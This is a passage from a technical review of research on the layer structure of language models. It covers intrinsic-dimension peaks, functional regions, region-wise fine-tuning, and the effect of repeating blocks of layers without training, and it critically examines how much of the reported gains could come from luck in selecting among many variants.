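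Language models seem just as exposed to this problem. If one layer writes a very large value to the residual stream, all the layers until the one that cancels it share that value, and they would form a block with sharp edges. The block would reflect a real property of the model, but it wouldn't show that the layers inside it do similar work. Very large values occur in language models, most often at the first token of a text.

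Wolfram and Schein reduce this risk by using the last token, where such values are less common, and by measuring cosine distance, which ignores a vector's length. Counting neighbours also limits the influence of any one text, since an outlier can take up at most one place in another text's list. Such values also could not easily produce the diagonal pattern they found, because a value that persists through many layers creates a square block.

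CKA can use a kernel that falls towards zero as two states move apart, instead of the dot product. An outlier then has a similarity of 1 with itself and about 0 with everything else, however long its vector is. Cosine distance does not help when the same entry is very large in every text, because all the vectors then point almost the same way. Rescaling each entry by its spread across texts helps in that case. The simplest check is to drop the most extreme texts or entries and see whether the block remains.

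### Dimension peaks and compression

Another way to look for regions is to measure a property of each layer separately and check whether it rises and falls at the same depths in different models. *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers* (Cheng, Doimo and colleagues, 2024) uses intrinsic dimension, the number of independent directions in which a set of points varies locally. A crumpled sheet of paper has an intrinsic dimension of 2 because two numbers are enough to give a position on it, even though the sheet occupies three-dimensional space.

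One can estimate the dimension $d$ of a set of points from the distances between neighbours. The number of points within distance $r$ of a given point grows roughly as $r^d$, so reaching $2k$ neighbours instead of $k$ means going about $2^{1/d}$ times as far. That is twice as far when $d=1$ but only 7% further when $d=10$. Cheng and colleagues inferred $d$ at every layer from such ratios, using the last token's state in tens of thousands of 20-token passages from each of three text collections.

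The researchers' five models (OPT-6.7B, Llama-3-8B, Pythia-6.9B, OLMo-7B and Mistral-7B) all have 32 layers and a width of 4,096. The intrinsic dimension was only in the tens. In each model, it rose to a peak partway through the layers and then fell. When the researchers shuffled the tokens, the dimension stayed low throughout. In Pythia, for which intermediate versions are available, the peak grew during training. The peak therefore seems to reflect something the models learn about language.

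In four of the models, the high phase starts around layer 6 or 7 and is mostly over by layer 20, or from about 0.2 to 0.6 of the depth. In OPT it runs from about layer 17 to layer 23, or 0.53 to 0.72. All five models have the same number of layers, so the difference can't come from the same pattern being stretched over more layers. OPT is the only one with absolute position embeddings, an older way of encoding each token's position, but its training also differs, so the cause is unclear. The peak is good evidence that the models go through the same sequence of phases, but OPT's later peak is clear evidence that the phases don't begin and end at the same depth in every model.

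Cheng and colleagues also found that states at the peak carry information about each other across models. To measure this, they took each text's nearest neighbour in one layer and looked up its rank among the neighbours in another:

$$\Delta(A \to B) = \frac{2}{N^2}\sum_{i,j\,:\,r^A_{ij}=1} r^B_{ij}$$

Here $N$ is the number of texts and $r^B_{ij}$ is text $j$'s rank among text $i$'s neighbours in layer $B$. The value is near 0 if the closest text in $A$ is always among the closest in $B$, and near 1 if the two layers are unrelated. By this measure, the peak layers of different models predict one another but not the first layer. Simple classifiers also begin to extract grammar and meaning reasonably well at about the peak. The researchers conclude that a model first forms an abstract representation of its input there.

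The choice of measure also matters here. Cheng and colleagues tried three alternatives to $\Delta$, and only CKA gave interpretable results. One of the other two measured the overlap of neighbours, much like the measure Wolfram and Schein used to find the diagonal.

*Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* reports what appears to be the opposite result, that intrinsic dimension falls in the middle layers, and also interprets this as a sign of abstraction. The choice of models probably doesn't explain the conflict, because one of them, Llama-3.1-8B, is closely related to the Llama-3-8B that Cheng and colleagues used. But the samples are very different. This paper estimated the dimension from at most 30 generated tokens on each of 50 maths problems, so many of its points are successive steps of the same answer, whereas Cheng and colleagues took one point from each of many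 unrelated passages. A layer could spread unrelated texts over many directions and still keep the steps of one calculation close together.

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues (2025) also describe compression in the middle layers and link it to attention sinks, tokens that receive a large share of the attention regardless of their meaning. This compression can coexist with a peak in intrinsic dimension. If one token's hidden state has a much larger norm than the others, most of the variation within a text lies along a single direction, so a measure that covers all the tokens will show compression, while one that uses only the last tokens of different texts would not. Comparing two models on either property requires the same texts, tokens and estimator for both.

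### What the middle layers contribute

Regions with similar geometry may still do different work. *Unveiling the Reasoning Process* examines function rather than geometry in three Qwen3 models, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-12B. The researchers record the size of each attention head's output at every step while a model answers a maths problem, producing one series of numbers per head. For each pair of heads, they measure how well the two series predict their own next values. Some of the predictive information is available from either series alone, and some only from both together.

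*Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* labels heads rich in joint information as composition heads and heads rich in duplicated information as preservation heads. Composition heads are concentrated inside the stack, and preservation heads towards its ends. The sample is only ten GSM8K questions, and the size of a head's output is weak evidence of its content. The labels would be hard to trust without the follow-up experiment, in which the researchers removed heads one after another. Accuracy on GSM8K fell fastest when they removed composition heads first, slowest when they removed preservation heads first, and at a rate in between when they removed heads at random.

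The same paper tests whether middle layers represent rules independently of the words. The sequences "cat dog dog cat" and "oil pig pig oil" share no words but follow the same pattern, ABBA. CKA between the states for two such vocabularies rises in the middle layers. But this comparison mixes three-word and four-word patterns, so CKA might rise only because the states for both vocabularies separate short sequences from long ones.

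A second test avoids the problem by using only four-word patterns. The researchers trained a classifier on one vocabulary to recognise the pattern from what a layer adds to the residual stream, then tested it on the other vocabulary. It did best in the middle layers, where the visible word was harder to identify. This is better evidence that the middle layers of several model families turn words into something more abstract, at least for very simple rules.

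The models differ in how this work is arranged across their layers. Composition and preservation heads alternate through the intermediate layers of Llama, while Gemma has a broad, noisy composition region without sharp boundaries. The profile also depends on whether the analysis includes only the feed-forward networks or attention as well. The paper still counts all five models as showing the same pattern, because the outermost layers are not the main site of composition in any of them. It describes the middle stage as a functional regime "rather than as a fixed layer interval". That reading is reasonable, but it means dropping the claim that the same unit could be found at the same depth in another model.

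### Different functions in the same layers

In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) found a division of labour among neurons but not among layers. A division among layers might, for example, place arithmetic in one run of layers and social understanding in another. The researchers studied six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters, from the Mistral, Qwen, OLMo and Llama families, on 46 tasks. Eight tasks tested language, 20 tested formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and code), nine tested reasoning about physical objects and nine tested reasoning about people.

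For each task, the researchers wrote pairs of nearly identical inputs with different correct answers, such as "65 + 16 =" and "86 + 16 =". They then estimated how much each feed-forward neuron contributed to the right answer:

$$\text{attribution}_i = (z_i^{\text{original}} - z_i^{\text{alternative}})\,\nabla_i \mathcal{L}$$

Here $z_i$ is the neuron's activation on each input, and $\nabla_i \mathcal{L}$ is the rate at which the model's preference for the correct answer changes with that activation. A neuron scores highly if its activation differs between the two inputs and the answer depends on that activation. The top 0.1% of neurons for one task overlapped with those for another by 12.9% on average when the tasks were in the same domain, and by 3.0% when they were in different domains.

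Attribution is approximate, so Han and colleagues also disabled the top neurons for one task and tested the model on another. They disabled the neurons by replacing their activations with those from the alternative input. Accuracy fell by 25.9% on average when the two tasks belonged to the same domain and by 2.5% when they did not.

| Domain of the disabled neurons | Fall within the domain | Fall in other domains |
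|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4% | under 0.5% |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0% | 3.0% |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0% | 4.1% |
| Social reasoning | 7.9% | 2.0% |

Replacing the activations with zero or with their average gave similar results, so the effect doesn't depend on pushing the model towards the alternative answer. Tasks in one domain share vocabulary, which could also make their neurons overlap. The researchers argue against this explanation using GPT-2, which represents the meanings of the words but can't do the reasoning tasks. Its neurons separate language from everything else but don't separate the three kinds of reasoning.

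The pattern of damage was similar in the six models. For each model, one can rank all pairs of tasks by how much disabling the neurons for one harms the other. The average agreement between two models' rankings was 0.59 by Kendall's $\tau$, which is the share of comparisons that two rankings order the same way minus the share that they order differently. On average, then, two rankings order about four comparisons in five the same way. This is strong evidence that large models from different developers divide their abilities in similar ways. The rankings contain no layer positions, so they don't show where in the stack the neurons are.

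Han and colleagues counted the top neurons at each relative depth. In all four domains, these neurons are mainly in the same mid-to-late layers, and only language neurons are also common in early layers. This is consistent with an early region that parses text and a later one that works on the result, but physical, social and formal reasoning share the later region. Deleting a layer there removes parts of several abilities at once, so deletion is a poor way to tell them apart. The counts are averages over the six models, however, and could hide a model whose reasoning neurons lie earlier than the others'.

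### Training one region at a time

Another way to test function is to train only part of a model and see which part improves a given task the most. Shao, Wang and Fang (2026), in *Layer-Informed Fine-Tuning via Three-Stage Functional Segmentation of LLMs*, did this with Llama-3-8B-Instruct (32 layers) and Qwen2-7B-Instruct (28 layers). To divide the layers, they gave each model the same questions in English and in Chinese, French, Spanish or Hindi (Ng makes a similar comparison of English and Chinese). In both models, the states for one question in two languages become more alike in the early layers, stay alike through the middle and diverge near the end. The states for different questions in one language do roughly the reverse.

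Shao and colleagues call the three regions conceptualisation, reasoning and textualisation. Conceptualisation ends at layer 2 in Llama and layer 3 in Qwen2, or 0.06 and 0.11 of the depth. Textualisation begins at layer 30 in Llama and layer 26 in Qwen2, or 0.94 and 0.93 of the depth. These boundaries match well between the models, but the early one depends on the definition used. They place it where the similarity curve first stops accelerating. On one logic dataset, the similarity between English and Chinese questions in Llama rises from 0.58 to 0.75 over the first three values, then climbs more slowly to 0.85 around layer 12. Placing the boundary at the top of the curve would instead end Llama's early region at 0.38 of the depth.

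Within the middle region, they label a layer idle if the states before and after it have a cosine similarity above 0.94. Llama has eight to ten idle layers, depending on the task. Qwen2 has none on three of the four datasets and two on the other. Gromov and colleagues similarly found that Qwen models collapse after fewer layer deletions than Llama-2 models, though they tested earlier models from both families. The caution about large values applies here too, because a large value that persists from one layer to the next raises the cosine similarity between their states.

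Shao and colleagues then trained each region separately, using a small set of added weights, on GSM8K and three logic datasets. The table shows percentage accuracy on GSM8K and ProofWriter, a test of logical deduction.

| Layers trained | Llama-3, GSM8K | Llama-3, ProofWriter | Qwen2, GSM8K | Qwen2, ProofWriter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.0 | 45.7 | 78.9 | 48.0 |
| First two or three | 74.0 | 37.3 | 75.3 | 45.5 |
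| Active middle | 67.9 | 57.7 | 75.8 | 53.5 |
| Idle middle | 65.2 | 48.1 | – | – |
| Last two | 56.5 | 46.4 | 72.3 | 47.5 |
| All | 67.8 | 56.1 | 74.5 | 53.2 |

On GSM8K, Llama gained most from training its first two layers, more than from training the region labelled "reasoning" or the whole model. The label fits this result poorly, since solving word problems is a standard example of reasoning. The result is also striking because training two layers adjusts only about a sixteenth as many weights as training all 32.

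Shao and colleagues attribute this to Llama's main difficulty on these problems, which they say is turning the question into an abstract representation. They may be right, but the best layers to train need not be the ones where the reasoning happens. A change in the first two layers alters the input of the other 30, so it can improve reasoning that happens much later. In the deletion experiments, Llama-3.1-8B lost much of its accuracy on GSM8K without its middle or deep layers, which suggests that these layers are still necessary.

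The same argument weakens the evidence for the label. On all three logic datasets, both models gained most from training the active middle, as the three-stage account predicts. But that region has 18 to 23 layers, while the early and late regions have two or three each, so it also had far more trainable weights. Training the same number of layers in every region would make the comparison fairer.

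The researchers also tried to find the critical region before any training by storing the weights of some regions at lower precision. For Llama on GSM8K, the two versions of this test pointed to different regions. When they lowered the precision of a single region, accuracy was lowest for the active middle, at 59.0%, compared with 60.3% for the first two layers. When they kept only a single region at higher precision, accuracy was highest for the start, at 63.4%, but it was 63.3% for the last two layers. Repeated runs varied by 1 to 2.5 points, so these differences are too small to identify a critical region.

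Training lowered Qwen2's GSM8K score whichever region the researchers chose. The model started at 78.9%, so it may have had little to learn from the training problems. The evidence for the early layers' advantage on GSM8K therefore comes from only one model, and training those same layers lowered Llama's accuracy on all three logic datasets, by more than eight points on ProofWriter.

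## Repeating a block of layers: the method and its first results

Training a region of layers changes its weights, so a gain in performance reflects both what the region did before and what it learned during training. Ng's method keeps the weights fixed and changes only the order in which the model runs its layers. He ran the first experiments between late 2023 and mid-2024 and published them in March 2026.

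### The sweep over start and end layers

For each test, Ng picks a block $(i, j)$ to repeat. The model runs layers 0 to $j-1$ as usual, returns to layer $i$, and continues from there to the last layer. In a nine-layer model, the block (2, 7) gives this path:

$$0,\ 1,\ \underline{2,\ 3,\ 4,\ 5,\ 6},\ \underline{2,\ 3,\ 4,\ 5,\ 6},\ 7,\ 8$$

The only new connection is from layer 6 back to layer 2, which normally follows layer 1. Every other layer still follows its usual neighbour, although the hidden state it receives has already been through the block once.

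A block that starts at layer $i$ of an $N$-layer model can end in $N-i$ places, so the number of possible blocks is

$$\sum_{i=0}^{N-1}(N-i) = \frac{N(N+1)}{2}$$

A model with nine layers has 45 possible blocks of consecutive layers, and a model with 80 layers has 3,240. Ng tests every block and plots the results on a grid, with the start layer on one axis and the end layer on the other. The colour of each point shows the gain or loss from repeating that block.

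Repeating $m$ of $N$ layers multiplies the computation per token by about $(N+m)/N$, as Sukthanker and Cameron (2026) point out in *There Is No Free Loop*. For seven layers out of 80, that is 9% more computation. They found that loops added after pretraining justified the extra computation only in a small model, though they trained their looped models, whereas Ng keeps his frozen.

### Why Ng expected it to work

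Ng's main precedent was Goliath-120b, which a Hugging Face user called Alpindale released in November 2023. Alpindale built it from Xwin and Euryale, two fine-tuned versions of the 80-layer Llama-2 70B. The combined model runs roughly the first 16 layers of Xwin, then layers 8 to 24 of Euryale, then returns to Xwin at layer 17. It keeps alternating this way until the last layer, going back seven or eight layers at each switch.

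Ng didn't consider Goliath's performance a breakthrough, but he was surprised that it worked at all, since no layer had received the output of a later layer during training. Still, Goliath isn't a pure case of repetition, because the second copy of a layer comes from the other fine-tuned model and has somewhat different weights. It also shows only that a model can still work when a later layer feeds an earlier one, not that this improves the model.

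The other clue came from Base64, an encoding that turns text into strings of letters and digits. Ng noticed that models from 2023 could read a question in Base64 and answer it correctly in Base64. He guessed that early layers translate any format into a common internal representation, middle layers reason in it, and late layers translate back. He presented the work on the forum Hacker News in *How I topped the HuggingFace open LLM leaderboard on two gaming GPUs* (dnhkng, 2026), where one commenter replied that web pages and badly decoded emails contain plenty of Base64. Ng accepted this but thought models still convert Base64 into a form their ordinary machinery can use.

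### Thirty-two questions

Testing thousands of variants on full benchmarks would have taken years on Ng's two consumer graphics cards. He first tried creative writing, scored by another model, but found this slow and unreliable. He settled on two probes (small sets of test questions) that need only a few tokens of output. One has 16 arithmetic questions and the other has 16 social scenarios.

A typical arithmetic question asks for the cube root of 74,088,893,247, which is about 4,200. The model must answer at once, without written working. Ng gives partial credit because models often get most of a number right and then drop a digit. His scoring code pads the shorter number with zeros and comes to

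$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{smaller number}}{\text{larger number}} \times \frac{\text{digits in the shorter answer}}{\text{digits in the longer answer}}$$

If the correct answer is 4,302,459 and the model writes 430,245, the first factor is almost 1 and the second is 6/7, so the score is 0.86. If the correct answer is 4,200 and the model writes 4,100, the score is 0.98. The probe therefore measures how close the model gets rather than how often it is right, and a variant could score higher just by dropping fewer digits.

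The scenarios come from EQ-Bench, a test in which the model reads about a social situation and rates how strongly a character would feel certain emotions. Ng chose the two tasks because they have little in common. If repeating a block improves both, he argues, the gain more likely comes from the model's structure than from an effect specific to one task.

### Qwen2-72B and the leaderboard

The best block for Qwen2-72B, an 80-layer model, was (45, 52), which means that layers 45 to 51 run twice. This raises the nominal parameter count from 72 to 78 billion. Ng applied the same block to a fine-tuned version of Qwen2-72B by Maziyar Panahi and submitted the resulting model to Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, where it came first.

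Ng reports the changes as percentages of the original score. Comparing his scores with those on the fine-tuned model's page, *calme 2.1 qwen2 72b*, confirms this.

| Benchmark | Original | Block repeated | Change in points | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (following instructions) | 81.63 | 79.96 | −1.67 | −2.05% |
| BBH (varied hard tasks) | 57.33 | 58.77 | +1.44 | +2.51% |
| MATH Level 5 (competition maths) | 36.03 | 38.97 | +2.94 | +8.16% |
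| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 17.45 | 17.90 | +0.45 | +2.58% |
| MuSR (multi-step reasoning) | 20.15 | 23.72 | +3.57 | +17.72% |
| MMLU-PRO (broad knowledge) | 49.05 | 49.20 | +0.15 | +0.31% |
| Average | 43.61 | 44.75 | +1.14 | +2.61% |

The gain of 17.72% on MuSR is thus about 3.6 points. Hugging Face's *Scores Normalization* explains that the leaderboard rescales multiple-choice scores so that random guessing counts as 0. MuSR has three parts, with two, five and three answer options, so guessing gets 50%, 20% and 33% of the questions right. If the rescaled gain was equal across the parts, accuracy before rescaling rose by $3.57 \times (0.5 + 0.8 + 0.67)/3$, or about 2.3 percentage points.

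Scores improved on five of the six benchmarks and fell on IFEval, although Ng's summary on Hacker News said that performance improved on all six. MATH and MuSR account for most of the average gain, and both scores vary between closely related models. Another of Panahi's fine-tuned versions of Qwen2-72B, trained in almost the same way but for longer, scored 3.6 points lower on MuSR and 5.1 points higher on MATH than the one Ng used. Ng's gains are no larger than these differences, although his comparison is better controlled because both of his models use the same weights.

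In the arithmetic grid, repeating almost any block that ended before about layer 60 raised the score, wherever the block started. Repeating only the very first layers lowered the score, as did repeating nearly any block within the last 20 layers. This agrees with the deletion experiments, in which the two ends of the network were the most sensitive.

### Qwen3.5-27B

Ng later studied newer models, including GLM-4.7 and Qwen3.5. *LLM Neuroanatomy II* reports a full sweep of Qwen3.5-27B, which has 64 layers and so 2,080 possible blocks. The best was (24, 35), an 11-layer block that raised the arithmetic score by 0.120 and the emotion score by 0.090, on scales from 0 to 1. The best block for emotion alone, (29, 34), raised the emotion score by 0.098 and the arithmetic score by 0.064.

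With 16 questions, a gain of 0.120 in the average score is equivalent to full credit on 1.9 more questions. Two answers improving from no credit to full credit would be enough to produce it, and so would small improvements across many answers.

Ng also measured 3,024 combinations of blocks. He then trained a statistical model on the measurements, used it to rank two million further candidates, and measured the 100 most promising. The highest combined gain (arithmetic plus emotion) was 0.240, from a variant that repeats four blocks and runs 31 extra layers. Repeating the single block (24, 35) had gained 0.210 with 11 extra layers.

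For the final comparison, Ng wrote 120 arithmetic questions (60 square roots, 30 cube roots and 30 multiplications) and took 139 scenarios from EQ-Bench. He re-measured 397 variants, about 100 from each kind of search, and kept those that no other variant beat in both score and size. Four remained, and each repeats one contiguous block.

| Block | Extra layers | Arithmetic | Emotion | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
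| (33, 34) | 1 | +0.018 | +0.095 | +0.112 |
| (31, 34) | 3 | +0.021 | +0.097 | +0.118 |
| (30, 35) | 5 | +0.028 | +0.098 | +0.126 |
| (26, 34) | 8 | +0.028 | +0.101 | +0.129 |

The earlier winners, (24, 35) and the four-block variant, are not on the list. Both are larger than (26, 34), so either would have made the list if it had scored higher. Their combined gains on the larger sets were therefore at most 0.129, down from 0.210 and 0.240.

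The balance between the two tasks also changed. On the larger sets, nearly all the improvement is in emotion ratings, while arithmetic gains less than 0.03. The new arithmetic set has a smaller proportion of cube roots, which may explain part of the difference. The larger sets give weaker support than the small probes did for Ng's claim that one block serves two unrelated abilities.

### A similarity test with four sentences

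In the second post, Ng also looked for the three regions directly. A reader named Evan Maunder had run one sentence through a model in English, Mandarin and Base64. The hidden states quickly became similar, stayed nearly identical through the middle layers and diverged near the end. Ng extended the test to separate language from content, using an English sentence about photosynthesis, an English line of poetry about the moon and the tide, and a Chinese translation of each.

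Averaged over the layers of Qwen3.5-27B, the cosine similarity between hidden states was 0.920 for the same content in different languages, 0.882 for different content in the same language, and 0.835 when both differed. The similarities of all six pairs were close to 1 by about layer 5, because hidden states at any one layer share a large common component. Ng removed this component by subtracting the average of the four vectors at each layer. After that, similarity depended mainly on language up to layer 5 and on content from about layer 10 to layer 50. The states became language-specific again from about layer 55.

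Four sentences are very few, and they confound content with style. One pair is textbook prose and the other is verse, so the middle layers might be grouping texts by genre rather than by meaning. Ng also reads too much into the negative similarities that appear after the subtraction, which he takes as a sign that the model actively separates content from language. Once the average is gone, the four vectors sum to zero:

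$$0 = \Big\|\sum_{k} v_k\Big\|^2 = \sum_{k}\|v_k\|^2 + 2\sum_{k<l} v_k \cdot v_l$$

If each vector has length 1, the six pairwise similarities must add up to −2. So if the two pairs with the same content each have a similarity of 0.5, the other four must average −0.75, regardless of how the model works.

The general shape is probably still right, because Shao and colleagues found a similar rise and fall with whole datasets of questions. Ng argues that repetition works in the middle region because that region is format-independent, so the block's output resembles the input it normally receives. That would explain why a second pass does little harm, but not why it would help. And if the middle region spans some 40 layers out of 64, many different blocks within it could be the best one to repeat.

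### Whether the block is a unit

Ng's boldest claim is that the middle layers contain units that span several layers. His evidence is that in Qwen2-72B, only repeating blocks of about seven layers helped. Repeating a single layer or a shorter block did not help, and repeating a longer block made the model worse. If a block carries out a seven-step procedure, repeating one step would be pointless, but repeating all seven would give the model another attempt.

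This is a reasonable inference from those observations, but the arithmetic grid fits it poorly. A unit with definite edges should produce a small area of improvement around the right start and end layers, but arithmetic improved for almost any start layer. Ng could reply that the long blocks contained the unit plus harmless extra layers, but then where the best block starts and ends is only weak evidence of where the unit does.

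The second post gives stronger evidence against the claim. On the larger question sets, doubling layer 33 alone raised the emotion score by 0.0945, while the best block, (26, 34), raised it by 0.1009. One layer thus supplied 94% of the gain on emotion and 87% of the combined gain. Ng reads the four blocks as evidence of a core unit around layers 30 to 34 that performs a complete operation. But if one of its layers gives nearly the whole benefit, the operation doesn't need the whole unit. (He jokes in the post that calling layer 33 a block "makes the story nicer".)

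All four efficient blocks contain layer 33, so that layer may produce most of the gain in each of them. Repeating (26, 33), the best block without its last layer, would help test this. If the gain nearly disappears, layer 33 is responsible for it. If the gain remains, several layers can each provide a similar benefit, which Ng's account doesn't predict either.

The small probes seem to have missed this effect. In a separate sweep, Ng ran each of the 64 layers between two and eight times, and the largest gain on the 16 emotion scenarios was 0.013. That sweep included layer 33, so doubling it gained at most 0.013 on those 16 scenarios, compared with 0.0945 on 139. Ng's original finding that repeating a single layer does nothing came from probes of the same size, so they could have missed a useful layer in Qwen2-72B as well.

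Layer 10 is another exception. Running it three times raised the arithmetic score by 0.077, nearly two-thirds as much as the 11-layer block (24, 35) did on the same 16 questions. Repeating three scattered layers, 19, 43 and 51, raised the total score by 0.115. These results might not hold up because they come from small probes, but the evidence that blocks of layers act as units has the same limitation.

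An informal replication has the same difficulty. The forum post *Duplicate 3 layers in a 24B LLM, logical deduction .22→.76. No training* describes blocks of three or four layers as indivisible and says that shifting a block by one layer removes or reverses the effect. But it also reports that maths improved when the layers ran in the order 13, 13, 14, 14, 15, 15, 16. This order repeats individual layers rather than the whole block, so it shouldn't help if the block is indivisible.

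### What happens when the middle is rearranged

In *Transformer Layers as Painters*, Sun, Pickett and colleagues (2024) tested whether breaking up the order of a model's middle layers severely damages performance, as it should if those layers form units that work only when whole and in order. They used frozen models, mainly the 32-layer Llama2-7B. They left the first and last layers in place and altered a central run of layers in several ways, widening the run until it covered nearly the whole stack. They scaled each benchmark so that random guessing scored 0 and the intact model scored 1, then took the median.

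From least to most damaging, the changes were:

1. running the middle layers side by side on the same input, averaging their outputs, and feeding the average back in, three times in all
2. running the middle layers in random order
3. running them in reverse order
4. running them side by side only once
5. skipping them
6. replacing all of them with copies of the centre layer

The first four changes all did less harm than skipping layers, so layers still contribute something useful in the wrong order and with unfamiliar input. This is evidence against describing the middle layers in general as strict units. Units might still matter for particular tasks, since maths and abstract reasoning suffered most from nearly every change. In one example, a model running its middle layers in parallel set up a word problem correctly but calculated 16.50 × 3 as 50.50. Pythia-6.9B tolerated reordering less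 well than Llama2-7B and Mistral-7B, so how freely layers can be rearranged varies between models.

The last result on the list, that repeating a layer was by far the worst change, comes from a different experiment from Ng's and so doesn't refute it. In Ng's variants every original layer still runs at least once, whereas Sun and colleagues replaced the surrounding layers with copies of the centre one. Their result shows that the middle layers are not interchangeable. The copies made the hidden states drift away from one another, and they conclude that repetition pushes the state out of the representation that the middle layers share. Lys and colleagues give a similar explanation for the losses they saw in Gemma.

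In an appendix to the paper, Sun and colleagues came closer to Ng's method by running layers of Llama2-7B two or three times, but the model stayed below its normal score. If they used only blocks centered on the middle of the model, as in their other tests, they tried at most 16, while a full sweep of a 32-layer model has 528. Ng could therefore have found a rare block that helps, but trying more blocks also makes it more likely that one will appear to help by luck.

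### How much of the gain could be luck

Suppose that no block has any real effect, and that each measured gain is a random number with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$. The randomness here comes from the choice of questions. Running the same variant on the same 16 questions may give the same score every time, but 16 other questions would have given a different one. Among $n$ independent scores, the expected number above $x$ standard deviations is

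$$n\,\big(1-\Phi(x)\big)$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a normally distributed score falls below $x$. For $n = 3{,}240$ this number drops to one at about $x = 3.4$, and the best score is on average slightly higher, at about 3.5 standard deviations. So if the change on a single question varies with a standard deviation of 0.12 (a figure chosen only for illustration), the average over 16 questions varies by $0.12/\sqrt{16} = 0.03$. The best of 3,240 useless blocks would then seem to gain about 0.105.

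Ng's scores aren't independent, which makes the problem smaller. The blocks (45, 52) and (45, 53) share seven layers and are tested on the same questions, so their errors will be similar. If the whole grid were equivalent to 100 independent scores, the best would lie about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean by chance. But correlated errors would also form smooth patches on the grid, so a smooth patch of improvement is not independent confirmation from many blocks.

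The variants also share an error, because Ng subtracts the same baseline score from each one. If the unmodified model happens to do badly on the chosen questions, every variant looks better. This might matter for the 139 emotion scenarios, where the four efficient blocks all gain between 0.095 and 0.101 although the longest is eight times as long as the shortest. Perhaps the unmodified model loses points there for some minor reason that almost any extra pass corrects. Repeating a few blocks that ought not to help, on the same scenarios, would test this.

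To guard against luck, Ng searches on one set of questions and judges on another. *RYS*, the code repository by dnhkng, recommends the same to anyone repeating the work. The top combined gain fell from 0.240 to at most 0.129, which shows why the precaution was needed. But Ng also used the larger sets to choose the best of 397 variants, so the final scores reflect some selection too. With the earlier illustrative figure, the average over 120 questions varies by 0.011, and the best of 397 useless variants would appear to gain about 0.03, as much as the best arithmetic gain in the final table. The emotion gains are about three times as large, so they are harder to attribute to selection.

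The leaderboard result for Qwen2-72B is less vulnerable to selection bias. Ng chose the block using only his arithmetic and emotion questions and, by his account, never looked at the six benchmarks while developing the method, so choosing among 3,240 blocks can't have inflated those scores. The benchmarks also differ in kind from the questions used to choose the block, whereas the larger arithmetic set for Qwen3.5-27B still consists of roots and products that the model must guess immediately. *Training-Free Looped Transformers* (2026) avoids the search by applying one recipe to the middle four layers of models from seven families, with no tuning for each model or benchmark, and reports gains. The recipe uses methods from numerical integration rather than plain repetition, so the results support the general idea of reusing layers more than Ng's version of it.

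The leaderboard result is good evidence that repeating this block helped one model somewhat, but it can't show that the block works as a unit. To show that, Ng would also have needed leaderboard scores for controls, such as repeating a random seven-layer block from the middle of the stack or repeating layers 45 to 51 one at a time.

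## Whether repetition helps in the same place in other models

Ng's best blocks in two models allow a first test of whether the useful block in one model predicts the useful block in another. In the 80-layer Qwen2-72B, the best block was (45, 52), or layers 45 to 51. Multiplying both ends by 64/80 gives roughly layers 36 to 41 of the 64-layer Qwen3.5-27B. The best block there was (24, 35), or layers 24 to 34, which doesn't overlap the predicted range. Other researchers have since looked for good places to repeat layers in other models, but most of them changed the method as well as the model.

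### The best blocks on one scale

The closest thing to an independent replication is *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas*, by Westerhoff, Olbrich and colleagues (2026). Prompted by Ng's post, they repeated every contiguous block of layers in Qwen3-8B and scored each version on six subjects from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test. Repeating layers 18 to 22 raised accuracy the most, without any training.

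The table lists this block alongside the others. Relative depth runs from the start of the first repeated layer to the end of the last.

| Model | Layers | Best block | Relative depth | Type of extra pass | Chosen on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-72B | 80 | 45–51 | 0.56–0.65 | plain | arithmetic and emotion questions |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 64 | 24–34 | 0.38–0.55 | plain | arithmetic and emotion questions |
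| Qwen3-8B | 36 | 18–22 | 0.50–0.64 | plain | MMLU-Pro |
| Gemma-2-2B | 26 | 10–13 | 0.38–0.54 | averaged | WinoGrande |
| Nine architectures | 16–48 | varies | 0.45–0.60 | damped | several benchmarks |

The centres of the four individual blocks lie between 0.46 and 0.61. Some clustering is to be expected, because repeating the first or last layers damages most models and leaves only the middle to choose from. But the agreement is a little better than that. If the best block were equally likely to lie anywhere between 0.2 and 0.8, the chance that $n$ independent centres all fit into a fraction $r$ of that range would be

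$$n\,r^{\,n-1} - (n-1)\,r^{\,n}$$

With $n = 4$ and $r = 0.15/0.6 = 0.25$, this is about 5%. The calculation treats the four results as independent, which probably overstates the evidence, since three of the models are Qwen models from one developer.

The evidence that repetition helps in a shared place more specific than "the middle" is poor. Ng's two blocks don't overlap, and their centres are 0.15 of the stack apart, which is more than nine layers in a 64-layer model and exceeds a tolerance of a tenth of the stack. However, Ng chose both blocks with 32 questions. If many blocks give nearly the same gain, a different set of questions could easily have selected a block several layers away. The size of the gain from repeating (36, 42) in Qwen3.5-27B would be more informative than the fact that it didn't come first.

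### The window at 0.45 to 0.60

*Training-Free Looped Transformers* makes the broadest claim about location, concluding that the best window is universally at about 0.45 to 0.60 of the depth. Its more detailed figures vary more widely, with the centre of the best window between 0.43 and 0.71 in models with more than 1.7 billion parameters, most often near 0.50, and between 0.25 and 0.56 in models with fewer than 1 billion.

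A range of 0.43 to 0.71 covers more than a quarter of the stack, so it is better described as "somewhere around the middle" than as a universal rule. In Llama-3.2-1B, which has 16 layers, looping layers 4 to 7 raised accuracy on GPQA by 1.8 points, and that window ends at the midpoint. The researchers hypothesise that specialised attention heads gather in the late layers, which a loop has to avoid, and that these layers make up a larger share of a small model.

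The method also differs from Ng's. If $F(x)$ is what a block adds to the residual stream, two plain passes add $F(x)$ and then $F(x + F(x))$. The paper instead takes smaller steps, which it calls damped. With two passes, the basic version gives

$$x + \tfrac{1}{2}F(x) + \tfrac{1}{2}F\big(x + \tfrac{1}{2}F(x)\big)$$

If the block adds about the same thing on both passes, plain repetition adds about $2F(x)$, twice the usual amount, while damped repetition adds about $F(x)$. Ng's sweep therefore shows which layers benefit from a larger update, and the damped version shows which benefit from a more finely computed one. There is no strong reason to expect these to be the same layers.

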